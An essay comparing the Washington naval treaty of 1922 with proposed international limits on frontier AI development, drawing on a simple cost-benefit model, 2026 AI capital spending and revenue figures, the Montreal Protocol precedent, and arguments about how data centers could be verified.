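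Some writers think the treaty hardly mattered. Bruce Berkowitz argued in 1987 that domestic politics would have prevented heavy spending on battleships anyway. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, describes arms control more generally as formally endorsing decisions governments have already made. Maurer answers that none of the three governments had decided on cuts this deep before Hughes spoke. The evidence supports him, since Britain had signed contracts for its four ships and the American and Japanese yards were still at work.

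Public opinion was a major reason the United States offered such deep cuts. Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican leader in the Senate, dined with Harding at the White House on 12 October 1921, a month before the conference. According to Lodge's diary, the president felt "very strongly about having our six battle cruisers built" but saw that he had to open with an offer that would "satisfy the desires of the country". Lodge did not believe that Britain or Japan would accept it. If they refused, he wrote, the responsibility would be theirs. Harding could then have asked Congress for the ships with much of the public behind him.

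Lodge was wrong about the other governments. May writes that the proposal was instantly popular and that the admirals at the conference were powerless against it. Beatty hurried back to London to argue against a ten-year halt, which he thought would ruin the shipyards that built large warships. Lloyd George's government wanted to spend less, so it was prepared to accept the halt without the Admiralty's agreement.

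## Restraint when AI spending is expected to earn money

Lloyd George's government lost no income when it gave up its four battle cruisers, because warships earned nothing for the treasury. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), by contrast, spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers, buildings full of computer chips that train AI models and run them for customers, and expect to earn the money back from those customers. Some researchers want governments to agree on limits for the most powerful models, because they fear that people could lose control of them or use them to cause a catastrophe. Limits would save money, as the naval treaty did, but would also cost the companies and their countries some of the expected income.

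### The condition with revenue

A government gains from a mutual halt in battleship building if the money it saves (C) and the security it gains (D) outweigh the security it loses (V) and the cost of checking (M). If the halted activity would have earned revenue R, the saving shrinks from C to C − R, and the condition becomes

C − R + D > V + M

In the earlier example, C was 38, D and V were both 50, and M was 1, so a halt was worth 37 to each side. If R is 60, each side gains 38 − 60 + 50 = 28 from a halt and loses 51, which leaves it 23 worse off.

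With R at 60, each government would rather continue even if it trusted the other completely. Even free and perfect inspection would only reduce the loss from 23 to 22.

A halt can still appeal to both sides if they believe that building would cause a harm neither could escape. Each must value avoiding that harm at more than 23. If only one side believes this, the other will refuse. The table shows one government's result if it values avoiding the harm at 40 and only a joint halt can prevent it.

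| | Rival builds | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| Government builds | 0 | +50 |
| Government stops | −72 | +17 |

This is again a prisoner's dilemma, but a worse one than with battleships. A government that cheats gets 50 instead of 17, a gain of 33, until its rival notices and starts building too. After that, it is 17 worse off in each period than if it had kept the agreement. In the battleship example, cheating gained a government only 13 and then left it 37 worse off. Revenue therefore makes cheating more tempting, even when both sides fear the harm enough to sign an agreement.

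R is easy to overstate. It should include only the revenue that new spending would create for both sides together, but a company's sales forecast includes customers it hopes to take from competitors. If everyone stops, nobody loses customers that way. Most proposals would also let companies keep selling their existing models.

Different people also make the spending decisions now. In 1921 the finance ministers who wanted to save money were paying for the ships. Shareholders and lenders pay for most AI, so a halt would save the public budget very little and would reduce tax revenue somewhat.

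### Who pays

Five American companies plan to spend up to $828 billion on buildings, chips and other equipment in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Some of this spending has little to do with AI. The ranges in the table come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly count of capital spending.

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
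|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| SpaceX, including the AI company xAI | up to $88 billion |

The sum is approaching the roughly $1 trillion that the United States spends on defense. It equals a little over 2.5 percent of American national product, although some of the money goes abroad. In 1921 the United States spent 0.9 percent of its national product on its navy, and Japan spent 3.3 percent.

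The spending is also growing quickly. Excluding SpaceX, the companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, puts their 2026 total at nearly three times the 2024 level.

Until recently these companies could pay for new buildings out of their profits. In the third quarter, all of the five except Microsoft spent more on capital investment than their operations brought in, and those four are borrowing more to cover the difference. Even Microsoft's planned spending for 2026 is about nine-tenths of the $183 billion in cash its operations produced in its last fiscal year.

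Governments contribute far less. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside about $53 billion over five years for making and researching computer chips. In 2024 China created a state chip fund of 344 billion yuan, or about $48 billion, and in February 2025 the European Commission promised €50 billion of public money toward a €200 billion plan for AI. Each of these multiyear programs is smaller than what the four largest American spenders now pay out in a month. The comparison understates the public role, especially in China, where local governments and state banks also support the industry, and American states help through tax breaks. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, cites an estimate that the sales tax exemption for data centers in Texas will cost nearly $3.3 billion.

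### What AI earns

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sell little besides AI, so their finances show most clearly how much money AI itself brings in. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) describes the securities filing that Anthropic's figures come from. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) collects press reports of what OpenAI told its investors.

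| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | almost 50% |
| Operating loss | $567 million | – |
| Adjusted operating result | profit of about $2.5 billion | loss of $10.9 billion |

The adjusted results leave out some costs, such as paying staff in shares. The revenue figures aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic counts all its sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

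Anthropic's revenue was twelve times that of a year before. The company blamed its operating loss mainly on computing capacity rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. Its net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of this was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares.

On these accounts, the two companies together still spend more than they earn, so C is greater than R. On the adjusted figures, stopping all operations would have saved them about $8.4 billion in the quarter. Investors keep funding them because they expect much higher revenue later. In November, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was aiming for a $1.4 trillion valuation in its share listing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The R that would make these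 companies oppose a halt is therefore mostly revenue they expect to earn in the future.

Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, though far fewer if sales keep growing. Contracts like these complicate C, because a halt would save the company little if it still had to pay for data centers that a treaty forbade it to use. When the Admiralty cancelled the *Hood*'s sister ships, it paid the builders for their work plus a reasonable profit. A government that stopped AI construction would also have to decide who took the loss, and the sums would be much larger than those for the ships.

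Suppliers depend on the promises too. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*, OpenAI signed large computing deals assuming it would earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and the results of Nvidia (which designs AI chips) and Oracle (which runs data centers) depend on whether it meets those commitments.

### Mahan's claim that sea power pays

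Private companies made money from battleships in 1921, so the contrast between warships and AI is less sharp than it may seem. Shipyards and armor works wanted the orders, and their profits and wages were part of Britain's national income. But the Treasury still lost heavily. Even if all £30 million for the four ships had become income taxed at the standard rate of 30 percent, the Treasury would have recovered only £9 million.

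Many people had also believed that a navy paid for itself more broadly. Alfred Thayer Mahan, an American naval officer, made the argument in *The Influence of Sea Power upon History* (1890). In Gamble's summary, trade by sea was an irreplaceable source of wealth, and a country that controlled the shipping lanes could profit from them and shut its enemies out. To win that control, it needed a concentrated fleet of battleships. Mahan wrote partly to persuade British and American voters to pay for such a fleet, and he complained that democracies "are not generally favorable to military expenditure, however necessary".

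By 1919 this belief had little influence on British budgets. Hankey treated the armed forces as a drain on production in his paper that year, and Amery argued for the four ships in 1921 on grounds of security. Later scholars have also disagreed with Mahan. Gamble notes that the historian Paul Kennedy took the opposite view of whether the Royal Navy created wealth in the twentieth century.

Mahan's claim was hard to check because no account showed how much of Britain's trade was due to its fleet. Much of the benefit he described also depended on having a stronger fleet than other countries, so the benefit shrank when they built more ships. AI companies, by contrast, have paying customers and publish quarterly results, so investors can find out within a few years whether their investments paid off.

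Larger claims about AI are harder to test, and some resemble Mahan's. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), an American defense scholar and a founder of semiconductor companies write that a great power will need its own cutting-edge AI "both for economic and warfighting reasons". A government that believes this will see a return on AI spending that doesn't appear in any company's accounts. Its belief could survive several years of losses, or it could fade as faith in the battleship did.

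### How the return could disappoint

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026. If the data centers and chips they buy last six years on average, they will lose about $120 billion in value a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of $108 billion in the third quarter, and they also have to pay for staff and electricity. The four larger companies have other income from AI, such as better-targeted advertising. But they plan to spend a similar amount or more next year, so revenue has to keep rising steeply.

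Prices, however, are falling. Lower prices on new models and contract discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. In June some business customers were already resisting the cost of AI, and one told Axios that some free models were as good (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). According to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026), OpenAI reported yearly revenue of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

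Investors have become nervous. On 30 October 2026 the companies in the Nasdaq 100, a technology-heavy share index, lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of the spending figures and partly because of a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. The economist Aleksandar Tomic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that heavy borrowing by these companies could make it more expensive for other businesses to raise money.

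A fall in share prices does not always reduce investment. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that it had reportedly trained for under $6 million, and Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value in one day. The large companies then increased their AI spending. In October 2026 their plans barely changed. Meta raised the low end of its planned spending range by $5 billion, and Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion only because suppliers were late.

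Households may be a bigger obstacle to AI spending than investors. In November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centers, and only one town out of dozens sided with the data centers, according to news reports quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters were worried about electricity bills and local control, according to Betz's *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (2026). These households are much like the taxpayers of 1921, since they bear part of the cost and see little of the revenue.

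When a town refuses a data center, the company usually builds it elsewhere, so these votes raise the cost of building without stopping it. If enough places refused, American companies would fall behind their plans while Chinese companies continued. The American government would then have a reason to seek a limit shared with China, since it would be losing some of the planned capacity anyway. It could also override local objections.

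### A slump could bring a slowdown without an agreement

In the example, a mutual halt benefits both sides, even without any shared harm, once R falls below 37. If investors came to expect revenue of only 20, each side would gain 17 by stopping together but would still lose 32 by stopping alone. Lower revenue expectations could therefore create the same opening for a treaty as the shortage of money did in 1921.

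But the example treats each country as a single decision-maker. A company that expects lower sales will cancel data centers without considering its country's security, so private spending could fall a long way before governments began to negotiate. A treaty would then save less money. Britain saved so much through the naval treaty because its government had just ordered four ships and expected to order more. An AI agreement would be most attractive financially in a similar period, when money was short but companies still had large plans.

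A slowdown of this kind would also be easy to reverse. Britain ordered new capital ships two years after its 1919 halt. AI companies that cut back in a slump would be free to start again when lending recovered or a competitor released a better model.

If private investment in AI fell, governments might replace it. In the mid-1930s they built warships partly to revive their economies, and a government that regards AI as essential to national power could buy unfinished data centers cheaply. A slump that hit one country harder would also make restraint more difficult, because the other would see a chance to catch up or pull ahead.

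In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026), the historian Niall Ferguson describes one AI race among a handful of companies and another between two superpowers, and writes that "the only constraints are financial and physical". If he is right, a slump would slow both races, but no rule would restrain them once it ended.

The venture capitalist Albert Wenger thinks governments should act before a slump. In *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a post on his blog Continuations, he proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centers each can build. He argues that businesses are years away from using everything current models can do, so each new round of spending earns less. A company that slowed down alone would lose its position, but all of them would save capital if they slowed together. In the terms used here, he believes C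 is already greater than R. He accepts that a slowdown would probably make the stock market fall, but thinks a fall now would be better than a larger one later, after more borrowing.

Losses at OpenAI and falling prices support Wenger's argument, but Anthropic's accounts are evidence against it. The company was paying extra for computing capacity at short notice, which suggests that customers wanted more than it could supply. With a limit on new data centers, it would have lost sales almost at once. Wenger's argument is therefore stronger for the industry as a whole than for its most successful company, which would have the most reason to resist a limit.

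### The Montreal Protocol

Governments have restricted a profitable product before. In 1974 scientists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and air conditioners, might be destroying the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs in 1987, and it took effect in 1989, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025). The original agreement required rich countries to halve their use by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments moved them to a near-total ban by 1996. Aaron Scher, who works on proposals for AI treaties, cites the CFC ban as a precedent in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*

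*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the protocol's success to clear scientific agreement about the danger, identifiable alternatives, and payments and technology for poorer countries. The alternatives reduced R because people went on buying refrigerators and chemical companies could sell a different coolant for them. If companies in the example could still earn 45 of the 60 from products the agreement allowed, a halt would cost only 15 in revenue, and each side would gain 22 from it without any shared harm.

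DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, because they cost more than CFCs and nobody would have bought them. It resumed the work in 1986 as limits became likely. The prospect of a treaty helped to create the substitutes that made a stricter treaty possible. DuPont could also afford to change, since CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue.

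The expected harm was also large. American officials estimated that the limits would cost tens of billions of dollars over several decades and bring trillions in benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths. On those figures, the United States would have gained by acting alone. It also lost no military security by giving up a coolant, so V was close to zero.

Older models and specialized systems are the closest substitutes for more advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, would halt dangerous advances while keeping current, safe applications available. These applications already earn billions, but they are a weaker substitute than a new coolant that kept food as cold as the old one, because current models cannot do the work that buyers hope future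 models will do. The leading companies charge more because their models are better, and during a halt competitors could catch up and force prices down. Customers would benefit, but the most influential companies would lose part of the revenue they were supposed to keep.

Governments also had more time to deal with CFCs. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that they began with the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed them to research but set no binding limits. He thinks AI is developing too fast for research to come before limits, and would impose limits first and decide later when to relax them.

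### Recent writing on the naval treaty and AI

Finke also studies the Washington treaty because it set numerical limits on ships that had not yet been built, as an AI agreement could limit the computing power used to train future models. He proposes an AI agreement lasting five years, extendable by two. A time limit reduces the revenue at stake, because some of it is only delayed. If a halt postponed both spending and revenue by five years, and investors valued money 10 percent less for each year they had to wait, the loss of 23 in the example would fall to about 9. The harm would also only be delayed, unless researchers used the time to make AI safer. Finke therefore wants the limits to loosen only when countries are better prepared for the risks.

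The draft treaty of 2025 borrows a narrower feature of the Washington treaty, citing its list of ships to be scrapped. The list named each vessel, which left little room for argument about what a country had promised to destroy.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, sees the treaty as a warning. Its *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks between the United States and China but opposes any binding agreement. It argues that Japan's withdrawal in 1934 left the other navies organized around limits that Japan no longer accepted. This is only partly right. Japan had to give two years' notice, and Britain and the United States laid down new battleships in 1937, the same year as Japan. However, they designed those ships to the old limit of 35,000 tons, while Japan's *Yamato* displaced more than 60,000. R Street also claims that the treaty merely reorganized the competition,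 which overlooks how much less the three governments spent on their navies in the 1920s.

R Street also objects that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. A model's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training, is a poor guide to what it can do, and a research program that obeys a treaty may look the same as one that breaks it. Dodge and Hochberg, who do not discuss the Washington treaty, make a similar argument about arms control in general. They call it a category error to count and cap AI like a weapon, because the same model can draft a legal brief, write fraudulent emails and help to design a protein. A battleship had no civilian use, so a government could give one up without losing trade. If military and commercial AI are the same technology, a government cannot limit military AI without losing revenue from commercial AI.

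They also think limits would favor China, which is behind and which they expect to cheat. Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. Hughes faced the same problem over the ratio between fleets, and he handled it by freezing each navy near its existing strength. A freeze on AI could preserve the American lead in the same way, but only if China could not secretly keep developing AI.

Dodge and Hochberg would instead deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them, while the United States moves as fast as possible. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that computing power cannot be inspected or capped. If a few suppliers control chips well enough to keep them from a rival, those suppliers can also help count them. Dodge and Hochberg do show that present controls leak. Singapore has charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted chips, and at least eleven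 Chinese organizations sought access to such chips through cloud services.

Wenger thinks a large data center is easier to find than a nuclear site that inspectors can visit, because satellites can see the building and its heat. But data centers can be built faster than battleships were, which leaves less time to find them. Finke reports that the fastest gigawatt-scale project plans to finish in 12 months, and that one company completed a leading data center in about four. If observers had a 10 percent chance of noticing construction in any month, a four-month project would stay hidden about two-thirds of the time, compared with 2 percent for a three-year battleship. If satellites raised that chance to 50 percent a month, the data center would stay hidden about 6 percent of the time.

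Inspectors can't tell what a data center's chips are doing by looking at the building, which can serve customers one week and train a forbidden model the next. Wenger's limit on total capacity avoids this problem because inspectors would only have to count buildings and chips, but it would also restrict harmless and profitable uses. The draft treaty's limit on training would preserve more of the revenue from those uses, but inspectors would need to know much more about how companies use their computers.
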